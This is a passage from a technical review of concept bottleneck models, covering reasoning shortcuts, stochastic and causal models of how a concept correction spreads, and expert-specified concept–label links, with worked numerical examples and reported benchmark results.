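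Vemuri and colleagues compared the model with a plain CBM and with one that has an ordinary hidden layer before the labels. AwA2 is a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Label accuracy | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 75.20% | 88.81% | 55.39% |
| CBM with a hidden layer | 72.63% | 89.15% | 65.00% |
| LogicCBM | 81.13% | 90.04% | 68.46% |

The ordinary hidden layer lowered accuracy on CUB, so extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain there. The choice of operations also matters, since LogicCBM's accuracy on CUB fell to 63.32% with only the eight simplest ones. On artificial pictures whose classes followed known rules about shapes, the model recovered the rules and made no errors.

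It is much less clear that the model learns real relations between concepts in natural images, because choosing the pairs at random worked as well as learning them. The bird model has 250 units for 312 concepts, which form 48,516 possible pairs, so random choice will miss most of the pairs an ornithologist would connect. Some learned combinations are also hard to accept as knowledge, such as the rule in the supplement to *LogicCBMs* that a conference room has both "glass" and an audience or neither.

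The supplement also shows that the accuracy depends on giving the concept loss a low weight. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 reduced accuracy on CUB from 81.55% to 41.9%. One possible explanation is leakage, in which the model reaches the higher accuracy by moving concept scores away from their meanings.

A learned combination also differs from an expert's rule because it is evidence for a label and doesn't restrict which concepts can be true together. For example, LogicCBM could learn that a sleeveless winter coat is a sign of some class, even if an expert would say that no such coat exists.

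### Reasoning shortcuts

Obeying a rule doesn't ensure that the concepts in it mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut: a model fits its training labels as well as possible, but with concepts that don't match the true ones. One of their examples is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts:

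| On the road | Concepts the model reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop |

Neither the training loss nor the test accuracy reveals the swap, because every action is correct and follows from the rule. The swap becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and drives on.

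Obeying rules that relate concepts only to each other is even weaker evidence that the concepts have their intended meanings. The garment taxonomy permits six descriptions, one for each narrow type. A network could assign any of the six to pictures of each type, giving 6⁶ = 46,656 possible assignments. Only one is correct, but all of them obey every exclusion and subsumption, including one that describes every shirt as "Goods, Shoes" and every shoe as "Clothes, Tops".

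Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by listing the ways a model could translate true concepts into reported ones and keeping those that produce the correct label for every training example. In the traffic example, "neither" must stay "neither", but the model can report each of the three situations that require stopping as any of the three. That leaves 3³ = 27 translations. Their main remedies reduce this number by different amounts:

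| What the designer adds | Translations left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Reconstruction: the concepts must allow a second network to rebuild the picture, so different situations need different descriptions | 6 |
| A second task: the same concepts must also give the right action for the ambulance | 4 |
| Concept labels for "pedestrian" | 4 |
| Concept labels for both concepts | 1 |
| Disentanglement: each reported concept depends only on its own true concept | 1 |

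These counts assume that the training data already contain all four situations, so more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce the 27 translations that remain.

Experiments by Marconato and colleagues support this. They trained models to add two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. Between 82.9% and 100% of the well-trained models learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When the same network read each digit separately, a simple form of disentanglement, none did. This is easier to apply to digits in separate images than to a street scene, where a program would first have to cut out the pedestrian and the traffic light.

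Disentanglement was not enough when the data were incomplete. With only 16 of the 100 pairs in training, models could exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. Marconato and colleagues tested the semantic loss, logic tensor networks (a fuzzy-logic penalty) and DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its labels follow from the rule. They measured the digits with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100:

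| Remedy, in addition to disentanglement | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Entropy term, which spreads predictions over all digits | 0.1 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
| Some concept labels | 21.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Entropy term and some concept labels | 41.5 | 98.6 | 88.0 |
| All three | 47.2 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

The semantic-loss model scored above 99 on the sums in every row, but never above 50 on the digits with any of these combinations. Adding a second task worked better. In a separate test with only a few pairs of digits, models that learned addition alone scored about 0 on the digits, while those that learned both addition and multiplication scored at least 98 with all three methods. This remedy requires another task that uses the same concepts in a different way.

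On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The guarantee made the actions consistent with the reported concepts, but it did not make the concepts accurate.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the analysis to models that also learn the label predictor, as a CBM does. These models have many more shortcuts, because a wrong label predictor can compensate for wrong concepts. When the task is to decide whether the sum of two small digits is odd, they count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. Reconstruction, the entropy term and contrastive learning did not improve concept accuracy beyond what concept labels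 achieved. But contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same description, did stop models from merging several digits into one concept.

Complete concept labels prevent this kind of swap in an ordinary CBM, as they do with the swapped digits in the dispute over independent outputs. Shortcuts are a greater danger when a designer uses rules in place of some concept labels, which is also when rules improve accuracy most. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the identical roles of pedestrians and red lights in the stop rule, and suggests checking whether the rules permit exactly one assignment of meanings to the concepts. If they permit several, the designer needs more labels or another rule to tell the concepts apart.

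A label predictor can learn the wrong rule even when every concept is labelled. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM to recognise whether two digits have an odd sum, using pairs that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could get every training example right by checking whether the first digit was odd and the second even. With full concept labels, its F1 score for the label was 97 on familiar kinds of pairs but only 40 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. When they also trained the label predictor directly on true concepts, the score on those unfamiliar pairs rose to 97.

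## Statistical and causal dependencies, and how a correction spreads

Exclusion and subsumption determine what a correction implies for other concepts, but looser relations such as correlation and causation usually don't. With these looser relations, how much a correction to one concept should change the others depends on what kind of information the correction gives.

### Three readings of a correction

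Suppose that 30% of the knees in a clinic have lost cartilage, and that this loss causes both a narrow joint space and bone spurs. The joint space is narrow in 80% of the knees that have lost cartilage and in 10% of the others. For bone spurs, the figures are 70% and 20%. "Narrow joint space" can then become true in three ways:

- A doctor observes it. Narrowing is evidence of cartilage loss, whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77. Bone spurs become more likely too.
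- Somebody causes it. Pressing the bones together narrows the space without damaging any cartilage, so the other two probabilities stay the same. Researchers on causality write this as do(narrow).
- A user overwrites the model's score. In a plain CBM, no other concept score changes.

| Event | Cartilage loss | Narrow joint space | Bone spurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Observing a narrow joint space | 0.77 | 1 | 0.59 |
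| Causing a narrow joint space | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Overwriting the score for a narrow joint space | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Observing cartilage loss | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Causing cartilage loss | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Overwriting the score for cartilage loss | 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

When a radiologist corrects a concept, she reports something that was already true of the knee, so her correction is an observation about the patient. The plain model implements it as a causal intervention on the network, setting one number and recomputing only what depends on that number. Researchers use the word "intervention" for both, which may be why they disagree about what should follow from a correction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues treat a correction as an observation, while Chen and Zhao treat it as a causal intervention.

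In Chen and Zhao's example, knowing that a patient smokes should raise the probability of lung cancer. This fits both readings, because smoking causes the cancer. The readings differ if the user corrects "lung cancer" instead. Learning that a patient has the disease makes it more likely that he smokes, but giving somebody the disease would not make him more likely to smoke. The observational reading is right for an ordinary correction.

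After a correction to concept i, the right score for concept j is P(cⱼ | x, cᵢ), which still depends on the picture x. If the X-ray clearly shows healthy cartilage, correcting the joint space concept should hardly change the cartilage score. But if a model gets one part of a blurred picture wrong, it may have got the rest wrong too, so a correction can also be a reason to trust its other scores less.

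### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits. For each picture, the network outputs a mean for every logit and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the logits vary together. If S is the set of corrected concepts and R the rest, correcting the logits in S to η′ changes the means of the others to

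μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S).

The last factor is the size of the correction, and the first matrix passes it on to related concepts. The inverse in the middle prevents double counting when a user corrects two concepts that largely reflect the same fact.

Suppose the logits for "primary colour: yellow" and "crown colour: yellow" both have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If a user's correction sets the first logit to 2, the mean of the second becomes

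−1 + 0.8 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.4.

The sigmoid of the second logit's mean rises from 0.27 to 0.80, so one correction has changed the model's prediction for both concepts. The second logit's variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because part of its uncertainty came from the first. If the correlation were zero, the second logit's mean would stay at −1, as in the plain model.

The value chosen for the corrected logit now matters more than in a plain CBM. When a concept was corrected to "true", Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of its training values. If that percentile is 2 and the model has already given "primary colour: yellow" a logit of 3, confirming that the bird is yellow would lower the logit by 1 and the mean for the yellow crown by 0.8. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the logit to move in the direction of the correction. They also keep it within a 99%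 confidence region around the prediction, so that one correction can't outweigh the evidence from the picture. For a single concept, the limit is 2.58 standard deviations. In the earlier example, the first logit would then stop at 1.58, and the second concept would reach a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.80.

Before any corrections, the model is about as accurate as its competitors. On CUB, it predicts 69.87% of species correctly, compared with 67.72% for a plain CBM with hard concepts and 69.24% for an autoregressive model. It outperforms them when users correct concepts, especially when they correct only a few. It takes about as long as the plain model to process a picture, while the autoregressive model takes 15 times as long. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* shows that a designer can add the normal distribution to an existing CBM without retraining the whole model.

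Kalampalikis and colleagues got a less favourable result on CUB, where some corrections to randomly chosen concepts lowered the stochastic model's label accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues mainly corrected the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5, but report that random choice also worked. The two groups' models also differed in concept accuracy before any correction (90.28% and 95.22%), so differences in training may explain the conflict.

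A normal distribution models correlation better than mutual exclusion. If eleven tail colours all have the same negative correlation with one another, that correlation can't go below −0.1 without making the covariance matrix invalid. Raising the logit for "black tail" by 2.58 standard deviations then lowers each of the other ten by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, although a black tail should rule them out. The covariance between two colours can be stronger if the picture leaves only those two in doubt. For a group known to be mutually exclusive, a softmax still works better.

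The model also learns its covariances from data instead of taking them from an expert. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that a user could edit the entries of the covariance matrix, but they leave this for future work. With 112 concepts, the matrix covers 6,216 pairs, so an expert could realistically check only a small part of it. If the matrix varies from picture to picture, there is no single version to check. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested a global matrix, the same for every picture, which is easier to inspect but was less accurate on photographs.

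### Causal graphs inside the model

A covariance matrix doesn't show which concepts cause which. De Felice and colleagues object that a plain CBM can attribute a lung cancer diagnosis to both "smoker" and "cough", which might suggest that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer. Their causally reliable CBM arranges the concepts and the label in a directed graph without cycles and computes each variable from its causes.

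The network first turns the picture into one block of numbers Uᵢ per variable, which stands for every influence that the graph leaves out. A variable without parents comes directly from its own block. Each of the others is a weighted sum of its parents' values:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ, where j runs over the parents of i.

The weights θ come from a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights for another calculation. It computes them from Uᵢ, so they can differ from one patient to the next. Suppose that for one patient the weights for "bronchitis" are 0.6 on "smoker" and 0.1 on "non-smoker". If the model gives "smoker" a probability of 0.2, bronchitis gets

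0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20.

If a user corrects "smoker" to 1, the score for "bronchitis" rises to 0.60, and the change continues to any variable below it, such as "shortness of breath". The child uses the parent's displayed value here, whereas in CREAM it uses the parent's latent block, so the arrows here describe the calculation more literally. Corrections spread only downwards, so correcting "bronchitis" doesn't change the score for "smoker", even though the correction is evidence about smoking.

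De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function whatever its graph, because the weights depend on the picture. This flexibility also means that a trained model can ignore an arrow in the graph. If the hypernetwork gives "smoker" and "non-smoker" the same weight of 0.6, bronchitis gets 0.6 whether or not the patient smokes. Only a concept's parents can pass a correction to it, but the graph doesn't guarantee that the correction will change it much. Chen and Zhao tested this model and replaced random concepts with their true values during training, which should encourage children to respond to their parents.

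De Felice and colleagues report that correcting a concept in their model improves later concepts in the graph more efficiently than in other models. Other groups' results with the model are mixed. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that its label accuracy on CelebA barely changed until more than five of the seven concepts had been corrected. Chen and Zhao used a different set of five CelebA attributes and found that the model performed slightly better than all the others they tested.

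In 2025, Dominici and colleagues proposed a related design called the causal concept graph model. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe it as learning how the concepts depend on copies of one another, with a vector for each concept instead of a single number. An expert can supply the graph, or an algorithm can search for it. On Fashion-MNIST with a given graph, training took more than eight times as long as training a plain CBM and used at least 36 times as much memory. The model was too slow to test on CUB. After corrections on CelebA, it predicted smiles more accurately than a classifier that received only the true concepts, so its vectors probably carry extra information about the label.

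### Compiling a causal graph into a circuit

In Chen and Zhao's Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuit (CNPC), the neural network still predicts each attribute separately, and a circuit of additions and multiplications outside the network represents how the attributes and the label depend on one another. An expert specifies the arrows of the causal graph, and the probabilities come from the training labels.

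The knee example has the same shape as the small graph that Chen and Zhao use to explain the method, with one cause and two effects. Let l, n and s stand for the values of cartilage loss, narrowing and spurs. The program writes the whole distribution as one polynomial:

f = Σ P(l) · P(n | l) · P(s | l) · λ_l · λ_n · λ_s

The sum runs over all eight combinations. Each λ is a switch, which is 1 if a question allows that value and 0 if it doesn't. Moving the sums inwards gives the same result with less work:

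f = Σ_l P(l) λ_l · [Σ_n P(n | l) λ_n] · [Σ_s P(s | l) λ_s]

Every sum becomes an addition node in the circuit, and every product becomes a multiplication node. To find the probability of a narrow joint space, the program turns off the switch for "not narrow" and evaluates the circuit once:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Turning off "no cartilage loss" as well gives 0.24, and dividing 0.24 by 0.31 gives the 0.77 for an observed narrowing.

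For a causal setting, the program first replaces every P(n | l) with 1, which cuts the arrow from cartilage loss to narrowing. The two evaluations then give 1 and 0.3, so the probability of cartilage loss stays at 0.30. The same circuit therefore gives exact results for both kinds of question, each in time proportional to the circuit's size, though for some graphs that size grows exponentially.

### Combining the picture with the graph

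If nobody has corrected anything, CNPC doesn't use the graph to adjust its attribute predictions. It weights each combination of attributes by the network's probability for it, and the circuit supplies the probability of the label given that combination:

P(y | x) = Σ_a P_circuit(y | a) · Πₖ P_network(aₖ | x)

After a correction, there are two distributions over the attributes. The network's uses the picture but leaves the uncorrected attributes alone. The circuit's spreads the correction along the arrows but ignores the picture. The exact answer would require knowing how the picture itself depends on the attributes and on everything else that influences it, so Chen and Zhao approximate it with a product of experts. The "experts" here are the two distributions, not people:

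q(a) ∝ P_network(a | x)^(1−α) · P_circuit(a)^α

The weight α lies between 0, which ignores the graph, and 1, which ignores the picture. Suppose only one yes-or-no attribute remains uncorrected, the network gives it 0.2, the circuit gives it 0.9, and α is 0.5. The unnormalised value for "true" is √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.424, and for "false" it is √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.283. The combined probability is

0.424 / (0.424 + 0.283) = 0.6.

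For a single attribute, this is the same as averaging the two logits. With α = 0.9, the value Chen and Zhao use when the test pictures differ from the training pictures, the result is 0.86.

If the circuit gives a combination a probability of zero, the product also gives it a probability of zero for any α above 0. An expert's strict exclusions would therefore hold even if the network gave a high probability to a forbidden combination.

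Less desirably, the first correction also changes unrelated attributes. For example, if an attribute is independent of all the others, has a base rate of 0.3 and gets 0.95 from the network, correcting another attribute with α = 0.9 lowers it to 0.39, because the formula now gives nine tenths of the weight to the base rate. This can help when the network's predictions are unreliable, but the formula is reducing the image's influence on every attribute rather than passing information along an arrow.

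### Assumptions and the error bound

CNPC depends on several assumptions:

- The attributes are complete, so the picture contains no further information about the label.
- The causal graph is known, and no hidden variable influences two of its nodes.
- Every direct cause of the label is an attribute, and the label causes none of the attributes.

Chen and Zhao call the last assumption natural for CBMs, but it fits some tasks much better than others. A Kellgren-Lawrence grade summarises findings, so it can reasonably come after them in the graph. But a disease usually causes the findings that doctors use to diagnose it, and a bird's species largely determines its colours. For those tasks, an expert's causal graph would have arrows from the label to the concepts.

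The error bound uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Write E_net for the expected divergence between the true distribution of the attributes after a causal setting and the network's version, E_graph for the same quantity with the circuit's version, and E_label for the circuit's error in predicting the label from the attributes. Chen and Zhao prove that

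error of CNPC ≤ (1 − α) E_net + α E_graph + E_label.

Setting α = 0 in this bound gives the bound for a model that only overwrites the corrected attribute. CNPC's bound is smaller when E_graph is less than E_net, meaning that the graph predicts the remaining attributes better than the network does. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but it suggests when the method should help.

The bound can't explain why mixing the two sources helps, because it is linear in α and so is lowest at α = 0 or 1 unless the two errors are equal. The advantage of mixing comes from a term that the proof drops, the logarithm of the product's normalising constant, which is never positive. If the attribute in the worked example is true, the two divergences are −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11, with an average of 0.86. The combined prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.51. The dropped term, ln(0.424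 + 0.283) = −0.35, accounts for the difference.

### Results on normal and shifted pictures

Chen and Zhao compared CNPC with five other models, including the stochastic and causally reliable CBMs. On test data like the training data, all the models performed similarly. CNPC was the most accurate at adding pairs of handwritten digits, however many digits the researchers corrected. It was also slightly ahead on Asia and Sachs, two datasets sampled from published networks of medical and biological variables.

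The differences were much larger when the researchers changed the test pictures. Turning the pictures upside down reduced attribute accuracy from over 92% to below 20% on the digits, and from over 85% to about 50% on CelebA. CNPC then led the second-best model by 23% on the digits after one correction and by 24% on CelebA after two. It also did best after corrections when the researchers altered pixels to mislead the network, or reversed the link between digits and colours that had held in training.

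These tests favour the graph because the pictures changed while the relations among the attributes stayed the same. In the digit task, the second digit is the first plus one (with 0 following 9) in 80% of the pairs. Once a user has corrected the first digit, a model could get about 80% of the sums right without looking at the second. If the relation between the digits had changed instead, relying on the graph would have lowered accuracy.

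The best value of α also depended on the pictures. It was 0.3 for normal pictures and between 0.7 and 0.9 for those with altered pixels. For upside-down pictures, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, where the model ignores the picture. A user would have to know that the pictures had changed before choosing a high value. Chen and Zhao suggest using a detector for unusual inputs to set α separately for each picture, but they haven't tested this.

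The experiments also do not show that the causal reading of a correction is better than the observational one. Chen and Zhao correct attributes from the top of the graph downwards, so they have already corrected an attribute's causes when they reach it. In that order, both readings have the same implications for the remaining attributes, as the two rows for cartilage loss in the table illustrate. A circuit that treated the corrections as observations would have produced the same results. A test that began with effects, such as a narrow joint space, would distinguish the two readings.

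### Spreading a correction in CREAM

In CREAM, correcting a concept normally doesn't affect its children, because they depend on the concept's latent variable. Kalampalikis and colleagues also describe how to spread a correction by working backwards from the corrected value to the latent variable that would have produced it, then running the network forwards again.

The first step recovers the logit. For a sigmoid with corrected value c, this is ln(c / (1 − c)). In an exclusive group, the other logits matter too, and solving the softmax for sᵢ gives

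sᵢ = ln(c / (1 − c)) + ln Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ).

Suppose the logits are 2 for Clothes and 1 for Goods, which gives Goods a probability of 0.27. A user who sets this probability to 0.95 raises the logit for Goods to 2.94 + 2 = 4.94. If the logit for Goods is 2 × z_Goods, then z_Goods rises from 0.50 to 2.47. The logit for Shoes also depends on z_Goods, so it rises by 1.97 if the weight on z_Goods is 1, but by only 0.20 if the weight is 0.1.

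The masks allow a correction to spread to other concepts. Reversing a fully connected layer recovers one set of latent values that reproduces all the concepts, including the old values of concepts the user hasn't corrected, so the correction doesn't spread. In the garment graph, Goods has its own latent variable, which the method can change separately.

The method has several restrictions:

- Each concept can have only one latent number, which slightly lowers accuracy.
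- Concepts must be soft, because many different logits round to the same hard value.
- In a softmax group, the corrected value has to stay below 1, since a probability of exactly 1 would require the other logits to be minus infinity.
- CREAM's latent variables can't be negative. Setting Goods to 0.05 in the example would require z_Goods = −0.47, which the method replaces with 0, so Goods stops at 0.12.

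Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on both versions of Fashion-MNIST by correcting Clothes and Goods first. Label accuracy hardly changed until they began correcting the concepts linked directly to the labels. They suggest that replacing negative values and similar problems may distort the correction, and that the connections from parents to children may be too weak to carry it. The second explanation seems more general, because the causal concept graph model, which doesn't use CREAM's inversion, behaved the same way when given the graph.

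The task may be a third reason. CREAM predicts the eight garment concepts with about 99% accuracy, so few pictures have a wrong score for Clothes or Goods to correct. Correcting these scores also can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover, since both are Clothes. A fairer test would use pictures on which the model confuses the broad concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend correcting the directly linked concepts, although they also present the spread of a correction from Clothes to Tops as an advantage of the design.

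### Correcting a whole group at once

Mutual exclusion reduces the number of corrections more dependably, because one answer can correct a whole group of concepts, as in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, CREAM reached its highest accuracy after one group correction with eight concepts and after two with eleven. Correcting concepts individually took six corrections with eight concepts and nine with eleven. These counts leave out the concepts Clothes and Goods because neither links directly to a label.

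On CUB, correcting about 20 groups of concepts raised label accuracy as much as correcting almost 90 single concepts. Group size explains most of this difference. The 112 concepts form 27 groups, with an average of just over four concepts each, so 20 groups contain about 83 concepts. The result shows that one answer from a user can replace about four, but it does not show that correcting a bird's wing colour improves the prediction for its tail.

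## Expert links from concepts to labels

Correcting a concept helps only if that concept affects the label. In a plain CBM, every concept affects the label, and training alone determines how. An expert can specify which concepts may affect a label, the sign and strength of each effect, and the direction of the link. In most CBMs the link goes from findings to disease, so the model predicts pneumonia from opacities on an X-ray. Since pneumonia causes the opacities, a designer can also model how each disease produces its findings, and then infer the disease from the findings.

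### Shorter explanations

CREAM's label mask A_Y determines which concepts may affect a label. With eight garment concepts, the score for "T-shirt" depends on Tops alone, so its explanation has one term. For example, with a trained weight of 4, a constant of −2 and a predicted value of 0.9 for Tops, the score is 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6. When the three season concepts are added, the ten labels have 16 links in total, so the average explanation has 1.6 terms, compared with 11 if every label used every concept.

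"It is a top" is a short explanation, but it applies equally to a pullover. It also explains only the score. If a softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities, a high score for "Sandal" lowers the probability of "T-shirt", so a complete explanation of that probability must also include Shoes.

An expert can also remove links after training. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a concept layer and a sparse linear label predictor to an existing network, so that users can look for implausible weights and edit them. In their user study, such edits improved performance in a new setting without retraining or data from that setting. Their skin-lesion model needed little correction. From eight concepts, it learned to associate blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks with malignant lesions and regular streaks with benign ones, which agrees with medical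 knowledge. Training may find the right links without an expert when the concepts are few and well chosen.

### Sign and strength

Starting values can mildly influence a weight's sign and size, which a mask doesn't set. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which introduced LaBo, starts a weight higher if a language model proposed that concept for that class. Training can then correct a mistaken link, but it can also weaken a correct one.

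Penalties act throughout training. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks*, predict psychiatric disorders from brain scans. Their concepts are connections between brain regions, which GPT-4.1 proposes with the help of terms from the neuroimaging literature. Each concept c can have an expected sign δ of +1 or −1, and a weight W from that concept to a class adds

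max(0, −δW)²

to the loss. If the expected sign is positive, a weight of −0.3 costs 0.09 and any positive weight costs nothing.

The formula applies the same sign to every class, including "no disorder". Weights of 0.2 for the disorder and 0.9 for "no disorder" are both positive, so they incur no penalty, yet a high concept score then shifts the prediction towards "no disorder". Applying the sign penalty to the difference between the two weights would fix this. The model also has a direct path from the scan to the diagnosis, which the signs don't restrict. On the larger of two datasets, the model was 0.9 to 6.0 points more accurate than ordinary graph networks, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it without the sign penalty, so the gain may have come from the concepts alone.

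Earlier researchers had also built neural networks and decision trees whose output could only rise, or only fall, as a given input increased. According to *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012), some of the decision trees classified less accurately under this constraint but were simpler and easier to understand.

Pang, Ke and colleagues, in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), specify how much each concept should matter. They showed a pathologist 50 pictures of white blood cells, ten of each type, and asked her to rate the importance of 11 concepts as high, medium or low. For an eosinophil, for example, granule colour is highly important and cell shape isn't. During training, they set one concept at a time to zero and measure the change in the probability of class k:

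Δ = | ŷₖ − ŷₖ without the concept |

The loss adds 1 − Δ for a concept of high importance and Δ for one of low importance. Because Δ is an absolute value, the loss constrains the strength of a concept's effect but not its sign. The loss would be the same whether removing granule colour made "eosinophil" less likely or more likely by the same amount.

The penalty moved the model towards the pathologist's ratings. In *Supplementary Materials for “Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models”*, Pang reports that the penalty raised Δ for granule colour in eosinophils from 0.20 to 0.40. For granule type, which the pathologist rated low for this cell, Δ fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

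The main test used pictures from other sources, including blood cells with different stains and imaging devices. Averaged over six network designs, the F1 scores were:

| Test pictures | Without clinical ratings | With clinical ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Scirep | 70.9 | 73.9 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| Skin lesions, DDI | 55.0 | 57.8 |

The ratings helped less on pictures from the original source. On blood cells, both versions already scored above 99. On skin lesions, the ratings raised the score by 0.1 to 1.4 points in four designs and lowered it by up to 0.3 in the other two. In Chen and Zhao's experiments, the causal graph also helped most when the pictures changed.

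On pictures from other sources, the score rose in all 18 comparisons, but the 95% intervals overlap in 17 of them, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share test pictures. A control with random importance ratings is more persuasive. For one network design, the score on RaabinWBC was 54.5 without ratings, 52.7 with random ratings and 58.4 with the pathologist's ratings, so the content of the ratings seems to matter, not just the disturbance to training from adding them.

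The gain also depends on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 5 instead of 1, the same design's score on RaabinWBC fell to 34.0. On the original pictures, the design scored at least 99 with every weight Pang and colleagues tried, so a designer who had only those pictures couldn't tell which weight would suit a new microscope.

### From disease to findings

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reverse the usual direction. Their model, XpertCausal, combines an image network that predicts 11 findings with a table in which a radiologist linked those findings to six labels:

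| Label | Strong links | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant finding | Unremarkable | None |
| Suspicious malignancy | Mass, nodular disease, irregular hilum or mediastinum | Opacities, pleural disease |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection | Nodular disease, opacities, pleural disease |
| Pleural effusion | Pleural disease | Mass, absent lung markings |
| Cardiac failure | Enlarged heart | Irregular hilum or mediastinum, opacities, pleural disease |
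| Pneumothorax | Absent lung markings | Pleural disease |

Of the 66 possible links, the table has 10 strong and 11 weak ones and leaves the other 45 empty. The categories set the starting strengths. Training then adjusts the strengths but can't add a link.

Several diseases can produce the same finding, and XpertCausal combines them with a formula called the noisy-OR:

P(finding k | diseases) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · Πⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ), where j runs over the diseases present.

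Here ηⱼₖ is the probability that disease j alone causes finding k. The leak λₖ is the probability that the finding appears for some reason outside the model. The finding is absent only if every cause fails to produce it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from 1.

In an invented example, "pleural disease" has a leak of 0.05 and links of 0.8 from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.3 from pneumonia. The probability of pleural disease is 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81 with effusion alone and 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.87 with both effusion and pneumonia.

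To get from findings to diseases, XpertCausal uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of the findings under each combination of diseases by how common that combination is in the training data, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that 20% of patients have an effusion and 10% have pneumonia, independently of each other:

| Diseases | Share of patients | Probability of the finding | Product |
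|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Effusion only | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.146 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.027 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.017 |

The products add up to 0.226, of which the two rows with an effusion contribute 0.163. Observing the finding raises the probability of an effusion from 0.20 to 0.163 / 0.226 = 0.72. It also raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to about 0.20. But if a doctor then confirms the effusion, the probability of pneumonia falls to 0.017 / 0.163, or about 0.11, because the effusion already explains the finding. A linear label predictor can't make this adjustment, because the finding adds the same amount to its pneumonia score whatever else is known.

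This also makes an empty cell less restrictive than a zero in A_Y. Suppose the X-ray also shows consolidation, which has no link to effusion but has a link of 0.8 from pneumonia, again with a leak of 0.05. Pneumonia becomes a much better explanation for the pleural disease, and the probability of an effusion drops from 0.72 to 0.48. A full explanation of a label can therefore need findings outside its row in the table.

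The noisy-OR also fixes the sign of every link, because under it a disease can only make a finding more likely. It cannot represent that pneumonia makes an "unremarkable" X-ray less likely. The table works around this by treating "no relevant finding" as a state that produces the concept "unremarkable".

The same formula was central to QMR-DT, a diagnostic network from 1990. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013) reports that the network had 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links, about 2% of the possible disease-finding pairs. A disease was linked to a finding only if the disease's expert-written profile included that finding. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) explains that the link strengths could come from frequency scores that experts had already recorded,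 so nobody had to reassess the 40,740 links.

QMR-DT assumed that diseases occur independently, while XpertCausal estimates the frequency of each combination from data. XpertCausal can also calculate its answer exactly by checking all 32 combinations of its five diseases, which would be impossible with QMR-DT's 534 diseases. Its image network supplies findings that a doctor would have had to enter in QMR-DT.

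### How good is the evidence for XpertCausal?

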